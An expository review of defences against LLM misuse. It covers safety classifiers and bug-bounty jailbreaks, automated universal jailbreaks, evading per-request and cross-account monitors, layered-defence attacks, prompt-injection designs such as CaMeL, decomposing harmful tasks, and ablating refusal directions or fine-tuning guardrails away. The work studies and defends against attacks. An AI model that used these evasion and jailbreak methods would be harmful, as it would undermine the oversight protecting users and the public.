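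The output classifier flagged the answers from one apparent universal jailbreak, but a fault in the service let up to 128 more tokens through. Testers therefore need to attack the whole service as well as the classifier.

The classifiers added far more protection than refusal training did. On a sample of the participants' prompts, attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model without refusal training and 14% against one with it. Adding the input classifier cut the rate to 2%, and using both classifiers cut it to 0.5%.

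However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it impractical. A later version for chemical weapons raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. It also cut the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The participants spent their thousands of hours attacking the prototype, not the later version with the low refusal rate.

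The later version would also affect chemists more than most users. It wrongly blocked 1.5% of chemistry questions from a general knowledge test but 26% of those from a much harder science test. Larger classifiers made fewer such mistakes, which suggests that better models could reduce the problem.

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a system that used classifiers to block questions about chemical weapons. Over a week, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got the system to answer all eight test questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. The participants had an automatic grader to tell them when an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would lack, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas it could repair a live service. Even with these advantages, the participants needed only six or seven days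 to find a jailbreak that Anthropic judged to be universal.

### A cheaper classifier that reads both sides

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026) traced some of the remaining failures to the first generation of classifiers judging requests and answers separately. An attacker could split up a request so that no part looked harmful, or get the assistant to disguise its answer. These attacks also made the assistant less capable: on a difficult science test, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and 32% under another. The difference between the two worried the researchers, because attackers might find a method that reduced capability even less.

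Cunningham and colleagues replaced the input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. This partly addresses the argument by Glukhov and colleagues that a filter cannot recognise a harmful answer in an unfamiliar code, because the exchange classifier can read any explanation of the code in the user's request.

The exchange classifier was expensive to run, so the production version uses it only for suspicious exchanges. A much simpler linear probe checks all traffic first, using the activations that the assistant produces anyway:

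*p*ₜ = σ(*w* · *h*ₜ + *b*)

Here *h*ₜ stands for the activations at token *t*, training sets the numbers *w* and *b*, and σ turns the result into a probability. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. They average the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens so that a single odd word does not trigger it. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the exchange classifier, and the system uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to block the answer.

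The probe may also avoid a problem that Ball and colleagues identified: a filter with much less computing power than the model may be unable to read a hidden request. If the model has worked out what the request means, the probe may be able to detect that meaning in the model's activations.

Cunningham and colleagues had people attack four versions of the system. In the table, a serious break is a jailbreak that got answers to more than five of eight target questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

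| System | Serious breaks | Attempts | Computing cost compared with first generation | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two separate classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Production version with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The production version had the lowest rate of serious breaks per attempt, but that rate is based on a single break. At the first generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 breaks on average. If breaks occurred independently, there would still be about a 12% chance of seeing one or none. The improvement in robustness is therefore plausible but not firmly established.

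The saving in compute is much clearer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the production version adds about 1% to the compute needed to run the assistant. It also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from the 0.38% published in 2025 to 0.05%, but the drop is about a third when compared with the first-generation system in the table.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the production version in an estimated 1,736 hours of testing. Bug bounty participants had not found one for the version with two separate classifiers either, but experts outside the bounty did, using automated tools and considerable effort. If bounty participants find no universal jailbreak, that is therefore only weak evidence that such experts couldn't find one.

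### The safety margin

Few people have an ordinary reason to ask how to make a chemical weapon, but programmers constantly ask about computer security. Anthropic sorts cyber requests to Claude Fable 5 into four categories, including "dual use" for requests that could help both attackers and defenders.

| Category | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
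| High-risk dual use | Security tests that imitate a break-in, code that exploits a vulnerability | Block until Anthropic can better control who has access |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing security updates | Allow |

The boundary between high-risk and low-risk requests depends partly on what other companies' models can do. Anthropic treats finding a vulnerability as high-risk if other widely available models could not find it. As those models improve, the same request may become low-risk.

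By design, the classifiers block the many low-risk requests that fall within the safety margin. The margin also limits what an attacker gains from fooling the classifiers slightly.

Suppose a classifier gives each of 100,000 requests a score from 0 to 100, and 100 of the requests are harmful. The service blocks every request that scores at or above a threshold.

| Threshold | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
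|---|---|---|
| 80 | 40 | 10 |
| 60 | 15 | 50 |
| 40 | 5 | 200 |
| 20 | 1 | 1,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 60 catches 25 more harmful requests and blocks 40 more harmless ones. Lowering it from 40 to 20 catches only four more harmful requests and blocks another 800 harmless ones, or 200 for each additional harmful request caught.

Suppose an attacker finds a way to lower any request's score by 20 points. If the threshold is 60, requests that would have scored between 60 and 80 can get through. In the example, 25 of those 65 requests are harmful. If the threshold is 20, requests that would have scored between 20 and 40 can get through, and only four of those 804 are harmful. The most obviously dangerous requests still score too high to get through. A trick that lowered scores by 85 points would defeat every threshold in the table.

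The margin works only if a low score usually means low risk. The four harmful requests that scored between 20 and 40 might look innocent but be the most dangerous of all. An attacker has good reason to search for requests like these.

Anthropic has moved these boundaries in both directions. It gave Fable 5 a wider cyber margin than any earlier model at launch. A report by Amazon researchers led to the model's suspension in June 2026, and Anthropic then added a classifier that blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

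Anthropic at first blocked almost every biology request to Fable 5 and sent it to a less capable model. In August 2026, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reported that a rewritten constitution and new training had cut these diversions by about 85% in the company's own tests. Better training can reduce both the harmless requests that a classifier blocks and the harmful ones it misses, while moving a threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. However, the 85% figure does not show whether the new classifier misses more harmful requests. The classifiers still block requests about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules, so professional biologists cannot use Fable 5 for much of their research.

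A lower rate of false alarms can also come from a change in the rules. Anthropic reports that its newest cyber safeguards, introduced with Fable 5.1, block 60% fewer harmless requests. This is partly because the company now allows the model to look for vulnerabilities, though not to write code to exploit them.

### Similar safeguards at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's safeguards for biology also work in two stages. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier first checks whether an exchange is about biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute then examines the exchanges that are. Anthropic's first stage checks for signs of a jailbreak instead of a particular topic.

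When OpenAI released GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that read activations to guard against cyberattacks, and it used automated attacks to find universal jailbreaks that its safeguards had missed. In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures count only the model's own refusals, so they do not show how many of the remaining requests the classifiers would have stopped, and they cannot be compared with Anthropic's results.

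Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also concentrates on severe dangers, tying protective measures to the capability level at which a model could pose a severe risk without them. Google (2026) describes safety filters outside the model as an additional layer. Such a policy shows which dangers the company prioritizes, but not how well its filters withstand attack.

### An automated attack on the classifiers

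In February 2026, Davies and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*. The paper reported that their automated black-box attack had produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers with about $330 and 660,000 queries.

The low price does not include the months UK AISI spent developing the attack. Even with the institute's help, a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce it. The institute notes that Anthropic designed the classifiers to stop attackers with less skill, less time and smaller budgets. The attack also set off many flags, so an ordinary user would probably have lost access, but the institute used accounts that were exempt from bans.

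This reply defends only the weaker claim that classifiers may put universal jailbreaks out of reach for most people, not that they can prevent them. Even this would change if someone shared a working jailbreak or a program that finds them, so UK AISI withheld some details of the method. The method defeated both Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers, and both companies have developed countermeasures.

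The result also shows a limit of human red teaming. The automated attack used 660,000 queries, more than three times as many as all the bounty participants together had used against the production version of Constitutional Classifiers++. A bounty of that size could easily miss a weakness that takes so many queries to find.

A real attacker who made that many queries would have to avoid being banned or keep opening new accounts. Whether the provider would notice depends on traffic-level monitoring, which UK AISI recommends because a classifier that checks one exchange at a time cannot detect a pattern across many.

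## The view that the service around the model must carry the defence

Most people who search for a jailbreak fail many times first, and every failed attempt on a commercial service passes through the provider's systems. Supporters of this view accept that an individual exchange will sometimes get past the model and its classifiers. They want the provider to notice the search while it is under way, fix the weakness quickly and limit what a successful attacker can do.

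*A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) argues that refusing every harmful request is critical only where a single answer could do outsized damage. Most misuse takes many requests, which gives the provider many chances to catch it. If a small share of users sends most of the harmful requests, banning those users prevents much of the harm, even if some of their requests have already succeeded. So even if Vassilev is right that every finite set of guardrails has some prompt that defeats it, a provider may still catch someone searching for that prompt.

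This argument works only for models that a company runs itself. Nobody monitors a person who has downloaded a model's weights.

### Noticing the search

Traffic-level monitoring looks for suspicious patterns across many requests and accounts. An iterative attack tends to produce such a pattern because many of its requests are slightly altered copies of earlier ones, and the classifiers block a large share of them. It can also take a very large number of requests. UK AISI's automated attack on OpenAI's classifier took about 800,000.

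Suppose the classifiers wrongly flag 5 of every 10,000 requests from an ordinary account, while an attacker's account sends 10,000 requests and gets 500 flags. Any one of those flags could be a mistake, but it is implausible that all 500 are. If false alarms are independent, an ordinary account has about a one in three million chance of getting at least 20 flags in 10,000 requests. A provider could therefore investigate every account that reaches 20 flags. The attacker would reach that limit after about 400 requests, long before completing the search.

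In practice, false alarms are not independent. A toxicologist or a professional security tester might get 100 flags in 10,000 honest requests, so the provider has to look at what an account is doing before banning it.

The attacker can also spread the search over many accounts. The table shows the same 10,000 requests, of which the classifiers still flag 5%.

| Accounts used | Requests from each | Average flags per attacking account | Average flags for an ordinary account with as many requests |
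|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 500 | 5 |
| 100 | 100 | 5 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.0005 |

Using 100 accounts helps the attacker very little, because an account with five flags in 100 requests would still stand out. With 1,000 accounts, about 400 would have at least one flag, but so would about 5,000 of a million ordinary accounts that sent ten requests each. If the provider suspended every account with a flag, it would suspend about twelve honest users for each attacking account. Waiting for a second flag would reduce the number of honest users suspended to about 11 in total, but would miss more than 900 of the attacker's accounts.

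The requests still resemble each other, whichever accounts they come from. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that uses this resemblance. An ordinary monitor first scores each request for suspicion. The system then converts the request and its conversation into a list of numbers *e*, which is similar for texts with similar meanings, and compares it with the centre *c*ⱼ of each existing group of requests:

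*j*\* = arg max ⟨*e*, *c*ⱼ⟩, over every group *j*

The angle brackets stand for a product that measures how alike the two lists are. If the closest group is not similar enough, the request starts a new group. When a request looks suspicious, or when a group collects enough moderately suspicious requests from different accounts, a language model reads the most suspicious requests together and decides whether to refuse the latest request. This step is slow but rare, so the system adds almost no delay to about 99% of requests.

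Six testers who knew how the monitor worked attacked it for two months, using 1,159 user identities. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues had designed it to catch harmful tasks split across accounts, but found that it also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variants of an attack after switching accounts. The testers could sometimes delay detection by disguising the connection between requests, and the researchers changed the grouping method in response.

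A provider's monitor cannot detect a search for jailbreaks that happens elsewhere. An attacker can develop a jailbreak on an open model and send the provider only the finished version, which may take just a few requests. The jailbreak must then transfer to the provider's model, where it may fail. Testing and adjusting it on the provider's service would create some of the evidence the attacker was trying to avoid.

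Providers do catch people this way. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, after its automated safeguards and investigators identified them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes further operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas that include fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. Neither the bans nor the disruptions show what share of misuse the company caught, because nobody knows how much it missed.

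### Layers that fail separately

Services usually combine monitoring with filters on the request and the answer, and with the model's own refusals, which security engineers call defence in depth. Suppose three layers each miss 10% of harmful requests. If the misses are unrelated, one harmful request in 1,000 gets past all three. If every layer misses the same requests, 100 in 1,000 get through, the same as with one layer.

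Wang and colleagues recommend testing each safeguard separately as well as in combination, because a test of the whole service can hide that one strong layer is providing all the protection.

An attacker who studies the layers may also do far better than one who doesn't. In *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) report that earlier attacks never succeeded against their layered pipeline on a set of questions about catastrophic weapons. They report that an attack aimed at the pipeline's layers succeeded on 71% of the questions, or 33% when the attackers had developed it on a different system.

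The researchers, most of them at the safety organisation FAR.AI, still consider layered defences worthwhile. They advise providers to hide which layer blocked a request by making all refusals look the same and take the same time, because a difference in timing can reveal as much as a message. The 71% figure is for an attacker who knows which layer blocked each request. Hiding the layer conflicts with the reasons for telling honest users why they were blocked, although a provider could still say that it blocked a request without saying where.

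McKenzie and colleagues also advise providers to keep the models they use as filters strictly separate from any they publish. Otherwise, an attacker could study a public copy where traffic-level monitoring would not detect it. They recommend testing layered defences with attacks designed for several layers.

These results do not measure how often the attacks would succeed against commercial services. The filters were allowed to block up to 15% of harmless requests, too many for any real service, but the models were probably much smaller than those large companies use.

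### Repairing a weakness quickly

A company that runs its own model can change the defence after every attack it discovers. In an approach called rapid response, the company takes a few examples of a new jailbreak, uses a language model to write many variants, and retrains its filters on these variants along with harmless requests. Training on the variants teaches the filters to recognise the jailbreak method even when the wording differs from the original examples.

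The benefit of a repair depends on how soon the provider makes it. Suppose people share a jailbreak that produces scam messages and use it 500 times a day. They get 1,000 messages if the provider repairs the weakness after two days, and 15,000 if the repair takes 30 days. The repair does much less good if an attacker needs only one answer and gets it on the first day. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend rapid response for harms that build up over many requests. Sharma and colleagues argue that a novice would need many detailed answers to make a weapon. If so, weapons might be among these harms, but a determined person could collect the answers before the provider noticed.

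*EvoDefense* gives some reason to expect retraining to work, because training its classifier on one unfamiliar kind of attack also helped it catch a similar one. However, the classifier Anthropic added after the Amazon report on Fable 5 also flags harmless programming requests more often, so a provider that makes many such repairs could make its product much less useful.

Repairing a classifier may also leave the attacker's search method intact. UK AISI describes its attack as a general algorithm, not a single trick that a company can patch, so an attacker could run it again on the repaired classifier. Each repair would still force the attacker to pay for another search and risk detection.

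### Giving dangerous abilities only to verified users

Some requests are dangerous from one person and routine from another. A provider could check who its users are and allow only some of them to make these requests. This would help the biologists and security testers whom classifiers now obstruct. It would also make the search for a working attack harder for everyone else, because unverified accounts would not have access to the ability. Under its policy for Fable 5, Anthropic blocks high-risk cyber requests until it can better control who has access.

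Verification also makes monitoring more effective. In the earlier example, an attacker who split a search across 1,000 accounts was hard to distinguish from ordinary users. If every account required a verified identity, that attacker would need 1,000 identities. Wang and colleagues recommend research on reliable proof of identity and on detecting when one person controls many accounts.

A verified user can still misuse the model or have their account stolen, and a convincing false identity may pass the check. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites a threat report about people who used language models to apply for remote jobs under fake identities. Strict checks would also exclude honest people who have no employer or university to vouch for them, such as independent security researchers. Wang and colleagues argue for both verified access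 and rapid response but offer no measurements for either.

### Assistants that cannot act on hidden instructions

In a prompt injection, the user is the victim, so banning the user would not help. The provider can limit what the assistant is allowed to do, so that an attacker gains little from a successful injection.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to find the notes from a meeting and email them to Anna, but the notes contain hidden text telling the assistant to send them to a stranger. A model that both reads the notes and controls the email program may obey the hidden text. CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in March 2025, splits these jobs between two models.

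*CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on the design, explains how it works. A privileged model receives the user's request and writes a plan as a short program to find the notes, look up Anna's address and send the email. A quarantined model reads the untrusted material but cannot use tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, carries out the plan.

The hidden text cannot add a step to the plan, because the model that writes the plan never reads it. But the text could still change a value that the plan uses, for example by making the quarantined model return the stranger's address as Anna's. CaMeL therefore records where every value came from and who may read it. Before each action, a policy written as ordinary code checks these records and allows or denies the action. A policy could block private notes from being sent to an address that came from the notes.

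CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injections on AgentDojo, a benchmark of assistant tasks, while completing about as many tasks as before, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the loss of usefulness as "comparatively modest" and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

CaMeL also needs more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured this on AgentDojo using OpenAI's GPT-4o. The median task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as with no defence. A simpler filter from the same paper needed only about half the input tokens of the undefended assistant, though nearly as many output tokens as CaMeL, and reportedly gave similar or better security. However, a filter has to neutralise each injection, and adaptive attackers have broken many filters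 that did well on benchmarks. CaMeL's protection does not depend on recognising the attack, so its results are less likely to worsen sharply when the attacker changes the wording.

Shkolnikov (2026), in *Composable Trust for Language Models*, separates authority from content in another way. The system ranks each input by the channel it arrives through: the operator's instructions come first, then the user's request, then documents, and finally web pages. Anything that combines several inputs takes the lowest rank among them:

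rank(result) = min(rank(input 1), rank(input 2), …, rank(input *n*))

A fixed program outside the model takes the task from the highest-ranked channel. It allows an outside action, such as sending an email, only if the inputs that control it rank high enough. Persuasive text on a web page cannot raise the page's rank.

Shkolnikov checked 8,729 arrangements of inputs and found none in which a low-ranked input could change the task or authorise an action. A proof extends the result to inputs combined through any number of steps. Unlike a test of sample attacks, these results cover every possible wording, but they assume that the program works correctly and that every input arrives with the right label.

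The proof does not cover what the model writes. To protect that text, the system has the model rewrite lower-ranked material as plain statements, without commands, before using it. In tests on Google's Gemma 4 26B, this raised the share of injections that failed to take over the answer from 27% to 94%, or to 87% against attackers who adapted to the defence. Scores on ordinary tasks fell from 77% to 73%, and the system needs one more model call for each additional untrusted channel.

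Some of the remaining failures were trivial, such as the model writing a haiku instead of summarising the relationship between two characters. Planted false claims could matter more. The system kept 82% of them out of its answers, up from 67%, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. The work is a single-author preprint, and the adaptive tests used only 30 scenarios per attacker type, so the text results are much less certain than the proof about actions.

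CaMeL has a similar gap, because hidden text in the meeting notes could lead the quarantined model to write a false summary, and the user might act on it. CaMeL also trusts the user's request, so it offers no protection when the user is the attacker. Shkolnikov's design ranks the user below the operator, but its proof does not cover text, which is all that someone seeking instructions for something dangerous needs.

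### Harmful tasks made of harmless requests

A harmful task is hardest for a service to detect when a user divides it into requests that each look harmless. The classifiers have little to flag, so the user may leave no record of failed attempts.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it named GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. It gave the agent tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation and claimed to be doing defensive testing for real security companies. Anthropic estimates that the AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

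At its peak, the operation sent several requests a second, which no person could do by hand. Anthropic eventually detected it because of this sustained activity. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations.

This case supports the view that monitoring can catch attacks that checks of single requests miss, but Anthropic noticed only after some break-ins had succeeded. The group's speed also helped expose it, and a slower operation with fewer targets might have lasted longer. Verified access could have made the operation harder to start, because the group would have had to prove it was a security company instead of just telling the model so. Anthropic has since expanded its detection and begun work on systems to spot autonomous attacks earlier.

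Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues measured how much it can help an attacker to divide a task into parts, using 50 multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology. They selected questions that well-guarded models refused and weak models answered wrongly. GPT-5 answered about 1% correctly when asked directly and at most 19% under the jailbreaks they tried. When a weaker model broke the questions into harmless-looking parts and combined GPT-5's replies, about 50% of the final answers were correct. On models that refused less, ordinary jailbreaks often worked as well as this method or better.

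These results probably overstate the help a real attacker would get. A guesser can get some multiple-choice questions right, and choosing an option is much easier than carrying out a laboratory procedure. The researchers also treated an answer as correct when three strong models agreed on it, and had no experts check it. Still, better refusals gave little protection against this approach, because the model never received the question it would have refused.

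One response is to judge a user's whole history instead of each request, but this works only if the user keeps the same account. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues designed their monitor for the harder case, where the parts of an attack come from different accounts. To test it, they built an attacker that divided computer security challenges among several agents without giving any of them the overall goal. The coordinating model solved none of a difficult set of challenges alone, but solved 37% to 40% with help from stronger agents.

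The researchers mixed these attacks into simulated traffic. The table compares their monitor with an ordinary one that judges each conversation separately. An attack counts as caught if the monitor refuses at least one of its harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations for each harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Each conversation separately | 75.0% | 2.72% |
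| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Each conversation separately | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Looking across accounts helped in both settings and caught attacks about 30% earlier in the researchers' tests. But both monitors caught fewer attacks in the larger stream at the settings shown, and real attacks are much rarer than one conversation in 100. A false alarm rate of 1.47% would mean refusing 14,700 of every million harmless conversations. A provider could use such a monitor to choose cases for closer review, but could hardly let it block users automatically with that many false alarms.

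Grouping requests also works only when there are enough of them to form a recognisable pattern. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues give the example of the person who detonated a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. That person reportedly asked ChatGPT several questions while preparing the attack, including whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Many people ask that question for ordinary reasons, so a monitor has little basis for linking a few such requests from one account.

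## Does breaking one guardrail break the others?

When a provider discovers an attack, it has to work out which kinds of request the attack works on. If it works on only one kind, a single repair may be enough, although the provider will probably need many such repairs over time. If it also works on others, someone who wanted something fairly harmless may have found a way to get something dangerous. The more that breaking one guardrail tends to break others, the stronger the case for a general defence over patching each weakness as it appears.

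### Why guardrails can fail separately

Models refuse more firmly on some topics than on others. *GRP-Obliteration* (Russinovich, Cai and colleagues, 2026) measured how often OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, a model with published weights, complied with requests from 44 categories when nobody was attacking it. It complied with 13% of requests overall. It never complied in 25 categories, including malware and terrorism, but it answered 70% of requests for medical advice and 50% of those for legal advice. Part of this gap probably reflects policy, since many developers want a model to answer medical questions. The category rates are all multiples of 10%, which suggests only about ten requests per category.

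Safety classifiers add to the unevenness because developers build them for particular dangers. Anthropic's chemical weapons classifier, for example, did not cover counterfeiting. A method that gets past the model's own refusals on counterfeiting could still fail against that classifier when used to ask about chemical weapons.

Refusal training also has to leave room for people with good reasons to ask. A question about opening a lock without its key is more likely to be innocent in a conversation about training locksmiths, so a helpful model should answer it more readily there. The same conversation gives no reason to answer a question about poisons. If a model has learned to make these allowances, an attacker who imitates a specialist may weaken the safeguards in that specialist's field and leave the rest intact.

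Hung, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Gray Zone*, tested this with eight harmful requests on topics ranging from weapons to fraud. They matched each request with specialist material from its own field, then tried every request with every piece of material, for 64 combinations. Another language model scored the answers from 0 for a complete refusal to 1 for full compliance. They also tried all eight requests after material about AI safety research. The table shows averages of their published scores.

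| Model | Material from the same field | Material from another field | Material about AI safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.88 |

Average scores were 0.25 to 0.32 higher when the material came from the same field as the request than when it came from another field, so the safeguards weakened partly by topic. But scores with material from another field were still well above zero. These results don't include the same requests without any material, so it is unclear whether unrelated material weakened the safeguards or the models would have complied anyway. Each topic also had only one request, so a single unusual request can skew the results. On Claude Sonnet 3.7, for example, a request about a conspiracy theory scored only 0.14 even with material from its own field.

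The material about AI safety research had a much broader effect. People who study attacks on language models have legitimate reasons to discuss every kind of harm, so a conversation about their work may make any harmful request look more innocent. Even with this material, one request about child abuse scored only 0.25 on Llama 4 Scout and 0.34 on Gemini 3 Pro, so one guardrail mostly held while the others failed. Hung and colleagues report that an automated attack based on this weakness succeeded on more than 93% of requests across seven leading models. They also trained a safeguard that reduced the success rate while preserving helpfulness.

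The experiment in the table excluded GPT-5 and the Claude 4.5 models because classifiers in front of those models blocked some of the specialist material, such as papers about viruses. A classifier for one field can therefore stop an attack that would have weakened the model's own refusals in that field.

### Whether different refusals share a mechanism

Guardrails could fail together if a model uses the same internal mechanism to refuse different kinds of request. Researchers look for such a mechanism in the model's activations, often by calculating a direction:

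*r* = average of *h* over harmful requests − average of *h* over harmless requests

Here *h* stands for the activations at a chosen point in the model. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction of this kind controlled refusal in several open models. Removing it from the activations made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. This suggested that one break could disable every refusal.

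In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) later found a more complicated structure when they calculated separate refusal directions for eleven sets of requests. Some sets involved harm, such as hate speech or help with a crime, while others contained requests that were too vague to answer or that asked for something the model couldn't do. The directions overlapped only partly, with pairwise cosines typically between 0.4 and 0.6. Directions for safety topics were more like each other than like those for vague or impossible requests.

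When Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, refusals collapsed on several sets of harmful requests at once, though between 30% and 50% of refusals remained for the vague and impossible requests. From geometry alone, we would expect much of one guardrail to survive the loss of another. If two directions have a cosine of 0.5, removing the first leaves the second with √(1 − 0.5²), or about 87%, of its length. The directions for different harms were therefore geometrically distinct but did not work as independent guardrails.

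Joad and colleagues also broke the activations down into smaller features and found that many kinds of refusal shared a core of them, while specialised features mainly affected how the model worded its refusal. Adding any of the eleven directions made the model refuse more often, whatever the topic, including when requests were harmless.

A smaller study, *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026), found that some refusals can fail separately. It compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals to reveal the model's system instructions. On Google's Gemma 2 9B, suppressing features linked to harmful content cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55%, but the model still refused every request for its instructions. Suppressing features linked to requests for its instructions cut refusals of those requests to 35%, while the model still refused 95% of harmful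 requests. However, the model often replaced a formal refusal with an evasive answer and revealed little more. Each test used only 10 to 20 requests. The study also did not compare one harm with another, so it does not show that guardrails against fraud and malware can fail separately.

A model may also recognise harm in one step and decide to refuse in another. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found a different direction for each, with an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between them on Llama 2. Adding either direction could make models refuse harmless requests. But when researchers also asked the model whether the request could cause harm, the two directions had opposite effects on its behaviour.

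This distinction could explain why breaking one guardrail only sometimes breaks others. An attack that makes one request look harmless might leave the model able to recognise other harmful requests. An attack that prevents the model from refusing after it has recognised harm could affect all harmful requests. Models may differ here too. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) examined four models and found that refusal tracked harm in two, although the evidence for one of these was only a correlation. Refusal tracked broader moral content in a third model, and the result for the fourth was unclear.

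Most of these experiments changed activations directly, which a person using a chat service can't do. They show that refusals on different topics share parts of a mechanism, but not whether an attacker can disable those parts with text alone.

### When an attack on one request works on others

Some text attacks also work on requests they were not developed for. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) studied the gradient attack from 2023, which adds an optimised string of tokens to a request. They made 1,200 strings for Gemma 2 2B, each optimised for a single harmful request, and tested them on 741 requests. Most strings worked on at least 2% of the requests (about 15), and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

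How widely a jailbreak worked across requests also depended on the model. In a smaller comparison using the same search method, a string optimised for one request worked on an average of 2% of requests on Llama 3.1 8B, 11% on Gemma 2 2B and 35% on Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

Ben-Tov and colleagues traced the difference to attention, the part of a language model that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Just before the model starts its answer, attention gathers information from the whole prompt at the final position. In each layer, the result is a list of numbers *c*, which is the sum of contributions from different parts of the prompt. They measured the dominance of a part *T*, whose contribution is *c*ₜ, as:

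*D*(*T*) = ⟨*c*ₜ, *c*⟩ / ‖*c*‖²

The angle brackets again measure how alike two lists are, and the dominance scores of all the parts add up to 1.

Suppose a user asks the cooking assistant for a cake recipe and adds an ordinary sentence. The request might have a dominance of 0.6, the sentence 0.2 and the rest of the prompt 0.2. If an attack string replaces the sentence, its dominance might be 0.8 and the request's only 0.1. The final position then carries little information about what the user asked for, so the string could have much the same effect after a request for biscuits.

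The measured strings roughly fit this description. Their dominance was about 1.5 times that of other text added to the same requests, including a jailbreak written by hand. Strings with higher dominance also tended to work on more requests. The correlation was 0.55 in one of the later layers of Gemma, which leaves much of the difference between strings unexplained. The relationship remained when Ben-Tov and colleagues looked only at attempts that the model had refused, so high dominance was not simply a side effect of success.

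They then tested a repair that does not depend on the topic. It finds the strongest 1% of the contributions from the user's text to the last few positions before the answer, and reduces each to a tenth of its size. On sets of attacks that had succeeded 60% of the time, the success rate fell to 9% on Gemma, 16% on Qwen and 24% on Llama. Scores on two tests of general ability fell by at most 2.2 points.

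One repair worked across many kinds of request because the attacks shared a mechanism. But the test reused existing attack strings, and an attacker who knew about the repair might find new ones that spread their influence over more contributions. The test also covered only one family of attacks on small models. A jailbreak in ordinary language, such as one that imitates a specialist, may work differently.

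### Attacks that change the model itself

Retraining a model can weaken its guardrails far beyond the topic of the training. Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft trained GPT-OSS-20B to comply with a single, fairly mild harmful request. Its compliance with harmful requests across 44 categories rose from 13% to 93%. The new rate was at least 60% in every category, and for terrorism it rose from 0% to 70%. They applied the method to 15 open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters and saw similar patterns in models besides GPT-OSS-20B.

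The retrained model's answers were not always useful. On a benchmark that also scores whether an answer would help the user, the success rate rose from 0% to 46%. This is a serious loss of protection, but the 93% figure alone overstates how much dangerous help the model gives.

The training seems to have changed how the model assesses harm as well as how it responds. Russinovich and colleagues asked Gemma 3 12B to rate 100 requests before and after the training, from 0 (harmless) to 9 (extremely harmful). The average rating fell from 8.0 to 6.0, and 93 of the requests received a lower rating. A general change in how the model assesses harm would affect many topics, which fits the broad effect on compliance.

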